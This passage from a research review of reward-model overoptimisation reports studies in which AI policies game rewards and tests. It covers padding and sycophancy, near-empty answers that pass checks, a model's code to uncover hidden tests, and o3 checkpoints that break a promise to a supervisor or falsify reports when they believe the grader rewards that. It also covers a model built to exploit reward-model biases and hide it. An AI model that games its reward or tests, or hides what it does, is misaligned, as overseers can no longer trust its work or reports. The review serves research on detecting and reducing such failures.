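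Reward models can also be biased toward concise answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. One based on DeBERTa, an older language model, picked the correct solution 83.7% of the time when it was the verbose one and 49.5% when it was the concise one. All four Skywork and AllenAI models did better when the correct solution was concise. The AllenAI model, for example, scored 56.2% when the correct solution was verbose and 81.2% when it was concise. These results are for reward models, so they don't show how much a policy would shorten its solutions.

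Penalising length can also lead a policy to exploit other features that the reward model scores highly. When Lamparth and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each token, answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but the confidence expressed in them rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and the policy's accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. This is probably because caveats take up words and reward models tend to score confident wording higher.

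### Agreement with the user

The bias towards sycophantic answers starts with the people who compare them. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used a language model to label the answers in about 15,000 human comparisons for features such as truthfulness and tone. Agreement with the user's stated views was among the features that best predicted which answer people chose. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and optimising against a reward model sometimes made answers less truthful.

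A small preference for agreement is enough to produce a very sycophantic policy, even if the reward model measures that preference perfectly. Suppose people prefer an agreeing answer 62% of the time, which corresponds to a score advantage of 0.5 under the Bradley-Terry model. If 30% of the reference policy's answers agree with the user, the optimal policy agrees 54% of the time when the KL penalty's weight β is 0.5, and 98% of the time when β is 0.1.

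The general rule follows from the formula for the optimal policy. The share of answers of some kind c becomes

share of c = (original share of c) × (average of exp(r/β) within c) / (average of exp(r/β) over all answers)

When β is large, the logarithm of each average is approximately the average reward divided by β, so

change in log(share of c) ≈ (1/β) × [ (average reward of c) − (average reward of all answers) ]

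Under light optimisation, a kind of answer becomes more common exactly when it scores above average. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) credit Shapira and colleagues with identifying this condition for sycophancy earlier that year, and report that best-of-n selection confirmed the predicted direction.

Other recent evidence is mixed. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a reward that penalises length might encourage endorsement. In their training runs, however, the length penalty did not change results on a test of sycophancy by a statistically significant amount. OpenAI's GPT-4o update remains the best-known case of sycophancy in a product.

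### A planner that searches for high scores

In a simulated robot task, a program can calculate the true reward, whereas chat experiments have no exact measure of an answer's quality. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, used the calculated reward to measure how much of a failure comes from the learned reward and how much from the optimisation method.

The planner starts from a cloned policy, which imitates recorded behaviour. At each step it generates 256 random variations of the cloned policy's next 20 actions and scores each variation with a reward model trained on preferences. It then averages the variations with weights proportional to exp(score/λ) and carries out the first action of the average. The weighting is the same as in training with a KL penalty, with λ in place of β. Gentle search uses λ = 3 and hard search uses λ = 0.01.

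For two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, the labels were 2,000 crowd-sourced comparisons. For a robot arm, Bakshi and Bose used synthetic labels as well as their own comparisons of pairs of clips, which they made without knowing the true rewards. The table shows the average true reward per episode.

| Task and labels | Cloned policy | True reward, hard search | Learned reward, gentle search | Learned reward, hard search |
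|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 980 | 480 | 262 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 396 | 468 | 356 |
| Open a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 1,090 | 707 | 504 |
| Open a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 1,090 | 851 | 216 |
| Slide a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 1,139 | 950 | 436 |

Hard search with the true reward beat the cloned policy in every environment except Hopper, so in those environments the losses under the learned reward were due to errors in that reward. On Hopper, the search itself caused some of the loss.

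The human labels on the drawer task gave the worst result. The cloned policy opened the drawer in all 10 of its runs, but hard search with the reward model trained on those labels opened it in none of 20. The arm pulled at the air about 10 cm short of the handle. Yet when the labeller picked a winner, the choice matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time, and the reward model predicted held-out choices with 97% accuracy, the best of any in the study.

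The trouble came from 55 of the 300 pairs, which the labeller had marked "can't tell". When Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It did equally well when they dropped 55 pairs at random, but never succeeded when they dropped the 55 "can't tell" pairs. The planner chooses among slight variations of one plan, so the reward model has to rank outcomes that look alike. No labeller preferred a hand that stops short of the handle, but the reward model favoured one because the comparisons hadn't settled whether that was better.

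A reward model for a drawer task, trained on 500 synthetic labels, was right on 88% of held-out pairs, but its scores had a correlation of 0.07 with the true reward among the planner's candidate plans. Held-out accuracy missed this problem because it was not measured on those plans.

Search sometimes helps. On a window-opening task, it raised the true reward from 295 to at least 375 with every number of labels tested. With 2,000 synthetic labels, it also became safe on the drawer task, but not on the plate task. The reward models were small networks and most settings had only ten runs, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger systems.

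### The wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues studied a failure that can grow while performance improves. They trained a simulated robot arm's policy to open the middle drawer, using rewards from Robometer, a general-purpose model that estimates from camera images whether a robot has succeeded. Before training, the policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the upper one in 14.1%. As a control, they trained the same policy using the simulator's record of whether the task was complete.

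| Reward used in training | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another visual reward model | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The rule for sycophancy explains the result. Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61. The average over all attempts was 0.32, because most attempts achieved little. Successes and wrong-drawer failures both scored far above that average, so both became more common, even though the failures scored slightly lower than the successes.

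The usual accuracy test, which compares a random success with a random failure, doesn't reveal the problem. Robometer scored the success higher in 85% of such pairs, but in only 54% when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. Its scores depended on whether a drawer had opened, but barely on which one.

Luo and colleagues also used the rule to predict, before training, what would happen in a second task, where the arm had to stack a red cube on a block while ignoring a decoy. They predicted that training would increase wrong stacks in only one of three arrangements of the cubes. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

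The drawer result also held on a physical robot. Over 120 trials per condition, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training against Robometer, while success rose from 10.8% to 17.5%. When the simulator's record was used as the reward instead, wrong-drawer failures rose only to 10.0%.

These two studies can separate causes that chat experiments usually don't, because each ran the same optimisation with a correct reward and measured outcomes that don't depend on taste, such as whether a drawer moved. A chat experiment that tracked only average quality could easily miss a harmful kind of answer that became more common alongside good ones. However, the robot results can't show which errors a chat reward model makes, and Robometer scores whether a task succeeded, which is narrower than what people want from an answer.

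### Loopholes in fixed tests

Policies also exploit rewards that are not learned from preferences. Tsymboi and colleagues trained one version of their model on instructions whose constraints a program could check, and it learned to write minimal, almost empty answers that passed the checks. They rewarded another version for matching a reference decision about which software function to call, if any. That reward favoured making a call whenever in doubt.

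In these cases the program followed its developers' rules exactly, but the rules were incomplete. Developers can read such rules, reproduce the failure and fix them. A reward model's bias towards longer answers is not a written rule, so developers have to infer it from the model's scores, and it may disappear or reverse on other prompts.

A fixed test of correctness also removes the direct incentive to write more. *Cliff* (2026) shows this for GRPO, a training method that compares each answer's reward with the average of a group of answers to the same prompt. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one 0, and a share p of N answers is correct. Adding up each answer's advantage over the group average, multiplied by its length, gives

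pressure towards length = N · p · (1 − p) · (average length of correct answers − average length of incorrect answers)

A policy trained on a learned preference score can raise its reward by padding an answer without making it more correct. If the reward depended on correctness alone, the policy would lengthen its answers only if correct ones tended to be longer.

Exploitation of tests is not obviously declining. In June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had run in the same setup. Some of the model's submissions contained code designed to reveal a task's hidden tests.

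### Policies that reason about their grader

A policy can write long answers because training rewarded them, without representing the reward model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls a policy reward-seeking if it instead forms beliefs about what its grader rewards and acts on them. The accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), points out that neither reward-seeking nor reward hacking implies the other. In one of the post's examples, a user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

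To measure the tendency, Højmark and colleagues changed the beliefs of two copies of a model by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted tasks finished at any cost. This conflict matters because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that everyone else shared it.

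They then gave each copy a programming task that required a certain tool, but it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The models were checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
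|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. The later checkpoints also sided more with the grader on harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Their preferences between other authorities, however, changed little.

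This evidence is indirect for preference reward models. The documents described an automated grader of code, the tests were mostly short programming tasks, and the trend comes from one training run. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested. They suggest that a chat model trained on human feedback might be most aware of rewards in conversation, but they didn't test one. One of the researchers said in an online discussion of the paper, *measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, that the method could probably measure sycophancy too, but that they had not explored this.

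Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a model built to exploit known biases of preference reward models and conceal that it does so. The original version, by Marks and colleagues, learned about those biases partly from invented documents and then exploited them. A language model can therefore use beliefs about a preference reward model to guide its answers. Researchers do not yet know whether ordinary training on preference scores produces such a policy. If it did, a developer could not rely on looking for one fixed habit, such as padding, because the policy's behaviour would change with its beliefs about the reward model.

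## Can tests before training show that a reward model is safe to optimise?

Training a policy takes time and money, so developers want to spot a bad reward model beforehand. Existing tests can catch plainly poor ones, but none yet shows that a reward model will stay reliable while a policy learns to raise the scores it gives.

### Accuracy on prepared answers

The usual test is a set of prompts with answers whose correct order is known. *RewardBench* (2024) has 2,985 prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. A reward model gets a prompt right if it scores the chosen answer higher, so guessing gives 50%. By early 2025 the best models scored above 95%.

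*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the test. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Most prompts come from real users' previously unpublished conversations. They cover facts, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Other prompts, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, have many right answers. These check that the model scores every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring any one of the right answers. The best model scored 84.1% overall and 66.3% on precise instructions.

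Developers often report several such tests. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), for example, uses six. Using several adds less evidence than it seems to, because reward models that score well on one test tend to score well on the others. Across 17 reward models, Malik and colleagues found correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 between scores on RewardBench 2 and scores on other benchmarks.

### From benchmark score to trained policy

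Malik and colleagues also checked whether a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts how useful the model is. They had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven tests of skills such as mathematics, programming and factual recall. These scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers.

This is good evidence about light selection. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of only 1.8 nats from the original model. If one answer in 10,000 has an undeserved high score, fewer than 0.2% of groups of 16 contain such an answer. The answers came from a fairly weak model, because stronger models got too many of the 16 right for the choice to matter.

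Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The researchers used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu policy with PPO, then averaged its scores on nine tasks. The policy averaged 54.1 before this training.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tülu model, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 |
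| Built on a Tülu model, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the three bad reward models, but among the nine in the top row, a 19-point range in benchmark scores made almost no difference to the policy. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, improved the policy by just 0.4 points, although it was the best of the 17 at choosing among 16 answers. The correlation between benchmark score and final result, calculated from the published figures, is 0.72 for all 17 reward models and −0.72 without the three bad ones. The negative figure depends on which models the researchers included, so it isn't a general rule. The researchers advise developers to copy the recipe behind a top-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

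These experiments measured usefulness more than safety. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from several training settings, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would still receive its peak score.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, did observe a collapse. They compared two generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing an answer. On pairs from RewardBench 2, Qwen3-14B was right 87.9% of the time and RRM-32B 88.5%. The researchers then trained a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. On other tests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

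A possible reason is that RRM-32B more often chose the right answer for bad reasons, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it used bullet points. On RewardBench 2, the reasons for 36.7% of its correct choices didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. A policy can earn more reward from such a model by adding bullet points, without becoming more sympathetic. But this compares only two models, and another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the models' reasons matched them.

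The content of a benchmark matters too. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports results for policies trained with 17 reward models. Accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in those results, while accuracy on a benchmark about cultural knowledge and values explained more than 60%. A broad benchmark can also miss a specific fault. Puri and Prakash's reward model favoured harmful advice in most new cases but still scored 85% on the safety part of RewardBench 2.

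### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

The size of the gaps between scores matters in reinforcement learning, and one reason is that it affects how fast the policy changes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this through the reward variance, which measures how spread out the scores are over the policy's own answers to a prompt:

reward variance = average over π of ( r(x, y) − average score )²

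Suppose a prompt has a good, a mediocre and a bad answer. A strong policy gives the good and the mediocre answer half the time each, and a weak policy gives the mediocre and the bad answer half the time each. Two reward models score the answers between −1 and 1:

| Reward model | Good | Mediocre | Bad | Pairs in the right order | Variance, strong policy | Variance, weak policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
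| Accurate | 1.00 | 0.99 | −1.00 | 3 of 3 | 0.000025 | 0.99 |
| Inaccurate | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 2 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Let p be the strong policy's probability of giving the good answer. If each answer has its own adjustable probability and there is no KL penalty, small gradient steps change the log odds of good against mediocre at the rate

2 · p · (1 − p) · (score of good − score of mediocre)

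The reward gap between the strong policy's two answers is 0.01 under the accurate reward model and 2 under the inaccurate one, so the policy takes 200 times as long to improve by the same amount with the accurate model. Nearly all of the accurate model's reward range lies between these two answers and the bad one, which the strong policy never gives. With a KL penalty, the small gap also limits the final result. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy under the accurate model gives the good answer only 55% of the time.

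For the weak policy, the accurate reward model is better because it quickly makes the mediocre answer more common, while the inaccurate one makes the bad answer more common. The best reward model therefore depends on the policy, and no single ranking can be right for every developer.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version for language models. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

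(reward variance)^(−1/3)

Dividing the variance by 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times as long. This holds for both the gold reward and the proxy, no matter how accurate the proxy is.

In their experiments, they used ArmoRM as the gold reward and a 2.8-billion-parameter model as the policy. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons, some between the policy's own answers and some between other models' answers from UltraFeedback. They also made a perfectly accurate reward by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The table shows three of the five trained models and this compressed reward.

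| Prompts with comparisons of the policy's own answers | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed reward, which was accurate but had little variance, improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, one proxy even raised the gold reward faster than training on ArmoRM directly did. After one pass, the rise in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. The negative correlation is partly a product of the design, since the researchers deliberately included the compressed reward.

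The reward model in the third row matters more for safety. Of the five trained reward models, it would have scored highest on an ordinary benchmark, but it was the worst at ranking the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues found that training with reward models of this kind worked poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

High variance speeds up learning but doesn't ensure that the policy learns the right thing. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance raised the proxy reward most for every policy, but it did not produce the highest gold reward because it was inaccurate.

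*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, proves that errors on answers the policy almost never gives have little effect, because each answer's influence on training is proportional to its probability. But the guarantee requires that probability to be exponentially smaller the longer training lasts, so it offers little protection in a long run. Underrating a mediocre answer can even help, by stopping the policy from settling on it before it finds a better one. Accuracy weighted by how much harm each ranking mistake was expected to do usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

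### Tests for particular weaknesses

A reward model can pass an accuracy test by relying on an accidental difference between right and wrong answers. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, tested for this by rewriting RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not change which answer is better, such as paraphrasing the text, adding typing errors or putting ten quotation marks on each side. In the mathematics items, every correct solution had its final answer in a box and every wrong one had it under a heading. Swapping the two formats cut one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

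All ten reward models tested lost accuracy, and they did worse than chance under some of the more adversarial rewrites. The most accurate of the seven conventional reward models lost its lead under 18 of the 28 rewrites.

This weakness matters for optimisation too. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. It was less accurate than a standard model on ordinary chat items (90.5% against 93.6%) but more accurate on rewritten ones (82.6% against 78.3%). When each model chose among 64 answers, a language-model judge preferred the choices of the model trained on paraphrases, so selecting a model by its score on the original benchmark would have led to the wrong one. But passing the rewritten test rules out only the weaknesses that its designers thought of.

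A more open-ended test is to search for the answers that a reward model scores highest, as a policy will do in training. The search can cover every possible answer if answers are limited to a single token. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced this whole-vocabulary search, which the later study of inherited value biases also used. Ten reward models scored every token in their vocabularies as a response to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, in one word. This was about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma.

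The two models the paper describes in detail gave words for minority groups some of their lowest scores, and one ranked them among slurs and violent crimes. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear mostly in the unsafe answers that labellers reject, so the reward models learn to penalise the words themselves. Most of the ten models also gave common words higher scores than rare ones.

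An accuracy test would probably not reveal either problem, but a complete search is practical only for very short answers. Llama 3's vocabulary allows about 16 billion two-token answers. For longer answers, the researchers used an algorithm that changes a text step by step to raise its score. This can find high-scoring answers but can't show that no answer scores higher.

Researchers can also examine a reward model's internal representations. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built MRMBench, a benchmark that covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each quality, they trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict an answer's label from φ(x, y), the list of numbers from which the reward model computes its score. They kept the reward model fixed. If the probe predicts labels accurately for new answers,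 φ contains information about that quality.

No reward model ranked high on all six qualities. UltraRM-13B, for example, reached 90.9% on coherence but 54.5% on harmlessness, for which the probe had only two possible labels. Huo and colleagues then trained policies with ten reward models of their own. For every quality, the correlation between the probe's accuracy and the policy's win rate was above 0.8.

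That is a strong result, but the ten reward models differed only in their base model and in how many comparisons they were trained on. Almost any measure that improves with more data would probably have correlated with the win rate. A probe also can't show how the information it finds affects the score. A reward model could represent harm perfectly and still give harmful answers high scores.

### Comparing the policy's own answers

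The most direct test is to optimise a trial policy and ask people about its answers. A developer saves copies of the policy at increasing distances from the reference policy, say at KL divergences of 1, 4, 16 and 64 nats, and samples answers from each to new prompts. People make two kinds of comparison without knowing which model wrote each answer. They compare each copy's answers with the reference policy's, which shows whether the policy has improved. They also choose between pairs of answers from the same copy, and the developer checks whether the reward model ranks those pairs the same way, since these are the kind of answers it will score next. If people's preference for the policy stops growing while the proxy reward keeps rising, training has gone far enough.

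Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation experiment was a test of the first kind, and it revealed the decline that the reward model's scores did not show.

The test is expensive. Detecting a true win rate of 55% takes about 780 comparisons per copy, if the developer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the difference. Four copies need more than 3,000 comparisons, and the developer must also pay to train them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the result depends on the algorithm, the policy's design and the amount of training, so a reward model that passes with one setup may fail with another. Best-of-n sampling avoids the training, but even choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of only 5.9 nats from the reference policy.

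Tests can easily miss rare failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects one answer in 1,000, people must read about 3,000 answers. Labellers' biases are a more basic limit. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that training and evaluation both rely on human approval, so their failures tend to coincide.

Developers can make the trial tougher by training a policy specifically to find exploits. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes such a "Hacker" policy, which searches for weaknesses in a fixed reward model before the real run. The real policy may still find others. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a recent family of language models, describes the same difficulty with training tasks that did not depend on a reward model trained on comparisons. Agents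 looked for loopholes in the tasks beforehand, but the developers kept auditing throughout training because the policy could discover shortcuts that this screening had missed.

### When the gold model shares the proxy's flaws

A gold model is a cheaper substitute for these human comparisons. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) treats the gap between proxy and gold reward as the measure of exploitation, but that gap does not capture errors that both models share.

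Suppose an answer's gold reward is its true quality plus an error S, and its proxy reward is the gold reward plus a further error E. Quality, S and E are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. The best of 1,000 answers by proxy reward then has these averages:

- proxy reward: 5.61
- gold reward: 3.74
- true quality: 1.87

The gap between the proxy and gold scores shows the effect of E. The effect of S is just as large, but it counts as improvement, so the measured gain is twice the real one. If S were a bias towards long answers, the policy could keep padding its answers and both scores would rise. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxy, to imitate preferences too complex for the proxy to capture. But a larger gold model's errors aren't necessarily independent of the proxy's, particularly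 when the proxy learns from the gold model's labels.

Some evidence suggests that reward models share errors. Christian and colleagues had their ten reward models rank more than 7,000 things, people and concepts, and compared these rankings with one based on 1.8 million votes by visitors to a website. Two reward models ordered about 78% of pairs the same way on average, while a reward model and the voters agreed on about 65%. Part of the difference may come from the task, since the voters saw pictures and answered a slightly different question.

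ArmoRM, one of the ten, ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first. It also supplied the correct answers in both Razin and colleagues' and Hong and colleagues' experiments. Razin and colleagues got similar results with a different gold model, which makes it less likely that their findings depend on ArmoRM's peculiarities. But a second gold model can't rule out errors that most reward models share, so researchers still need people to judge a sample of the optimised policy's answers.

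## What reduces exploitation, and by how much?

Developers can stop a policy from moving too far from its starting point, lower scores that look uncertain, train a better reward model, or collect better comparisons. Some of these remedies supply new information about what people prefer, while others only limit the harm from lacking it.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

The KL penalty and early stopping are the simplest remedies, and Stiennon and colleagues' human ratings support them. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked no better than early stopping, and neither remedy changes which answers the reward model overrates. For this reason, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge".

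A strong KL penalty also limits how much the policy improves. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained policies against small proxy reward models and scored them with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. With a single proxy and noisy labels, a KL weight of 0.2 stopped the gold reward from declining, but the policy improved much less than it could have.

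A developer can also replace the reference policy with the current policy from time to time. Applying the formula for the optimal policy k times in a row gives

π_k(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( k · r(x, y) / β )

In theory, then, k rounds with a weight of β produce the same policy as one round with a weight of β/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that the two methods reached similar proxy rewards, but resetting the reference policy gave a significantly higher true reward. The formula describes only the end point, so the difference must come from the route training takes.

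### A penalty stronger than KL

The χ² penalty, which Laidlaw and colleagues prefer, changes the shape of the optimal policy. Suppose the policy maximises its average score minus β·χ²/2. The solution is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · max( 0, (r(x, y) − λ) / β )

where the cutoff λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The policy never gives an answer that scores below λ, and above λ an answer's weight grows in proportion to its score. Under a KL penalty the weight grows exponentially.

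The flawed score from the earlier example shows how much this matters. True quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the score is exact except for a few answers of average quality that all score 6. The table compares a KL penalty (β = 0.5) with a χ² penalty (β = 0.065). If the score were exact, optimizing under either penalty would raise average quality to 2.

| Penalty | Flawed answers in the reference policy | Flawed answers after optimisation | Average quality |
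|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.01% | 69% | 0.62 |
| χ² | 0.01% | 0.7% | 1.98 |
| KL | 1% | 99.6% | 0.01 |
| χ² | 1% | 67% | 0.78 |

The χ² penalty removes almost all the damage from a rare flaw in the reward model. It protects much less against a common flaw, because the policy can exploit it without making any answer much more likely. Length and agreement with the user are common in ordinary answers, so the penalty probably does less to stop the policy from exploiting them than to stop it from producing strange text.

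Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, added the χ² penalty to DPO in a method called χPO. χPO replaces DPO's log(π/π₀) with π/π₀ + log(π/π₀), which grows much faster once an answer has become far more common than it was before training. They prove that KL regularisation can be too weak to prevent overfitting to the comparisons, and that χPO needs good coverage only of the policy it is compared with, not of every possible policy.

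For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to how often the agent reaches each situation and what it does there. In their traffic simulation, the policy that hacked its reward left cars standing on a motorway on-ramp indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so a penalty on rarely visited situations discourages it directly. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives their theoretically recommended strength as the standard deviation of the proxy reward times √(1 − c²), where c is the correlation between proxy and true reward. The weaker the correlation, the stronger the penalty, but a developer has to estimate c without seeing the true reward.

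### Why best-of-n gets worse, and an alternative

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit on how much reward best-of-n can lose compared with a good policy π*. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithm, it is

loss ≤ A/n + √n · ε

Here ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's answers, and A is the average of π*/π₀ over the answers that π* gives. The term A/n accounts for the risk that none of the n answers is good, and it shrinks as n grows. The term √n · ε accounts for the risk of choosing an overrated answer. It grows with n because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely as it is under the reference policy.

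When A is 16 and ε is 0.001, the limit is 0.17 for 100 answers, 0.05 for 1,000, 0.10 for 10,000 and 0.32 for 100,000. The best number of answers depends on A and ε, which the developer doesn't know and which vary from prompt to prompt. Even with the best number, in some cases the loss is on the order of ε^(2/3), or 0.01 here, while a better method could keep it near √A · ε, or 0.004.

Their alternative draws from the χ² policy without any training. It works in three steps:

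- Draw n answers, score them and calculate the cutoff λ from the scores.
- Go through a set of answers in random order, accepting each with probability (r − λ)/(r_max − λ), where r_max is the highest possible score. An answer below the cutoff has no chance.
- Return the first answer accepted.

Best-of-n searches the whole set for the highest score, so one overrated answer in 10,000 is enough to spoil it. The alternative usually accepts some other answer before it reaches the overrated one. This is a form of pessimism, which means giving less weight to high scores that the evidence doesn't support well. The guaranteed loss, again without constants, is

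loss ≤ √A · ε + β · A + ε²/β

This guarantee doesn't depend on n once n is large enough. Quality can still fall as n grows, but not below the guaranteed level. Setting β to ε/√A makes all three terms equal to √A · ε, which matches the best worst-case result any method can achieve, up to a constant. That choice again depends on A and ε, so β still needs tuning.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on questions with known answers, so they could use correctness instead of a gold model. The table shows the change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, wrote up to 8,192 answers per problem.

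| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-n | Pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimism helped most with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the stronger ones. Many of the differences on the other tests were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because that method used the best β while best-of-n used a fixed n. A developer who chose n well would have avoided some of the loss with OASST.

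### Ensembles that agree and ensembles that don't

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. If their mistakes differ, disagreement among them suggests that a score is unreliable. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose five reward models give a bad answer scores of 6, 1, 0, 1 and 0, and a good answer scores of 1.5, 1.4, 1.6, 1.5 and 1.5. The bad answer has the higher average, 1.6 to 1.5. The good answer scores higher under two more cautious rules, which are taking the lowest score (1.4 to 0) and subtracting half the variance from the average (1.5 to −0.9).

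Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data from different random starting points. The researchers selected from up to 12,500 answers per prompt. All three rules for combining the models' scores improved the final gold reward over the average single model, by up to about 30% with correct labels and up to about 75% with a quarter of the labels reversed. The cautious rules showed no overoptimisation in either case, but averaging did when labels were reversed.

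Exploitation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced the decline in gold reward but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model needed. The penalty didn't noticeably reduce performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. They trained reward models on human comparisons for summarisation and for a helpful assistant, and on human labels for factual consistency. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which also determined the text each one saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

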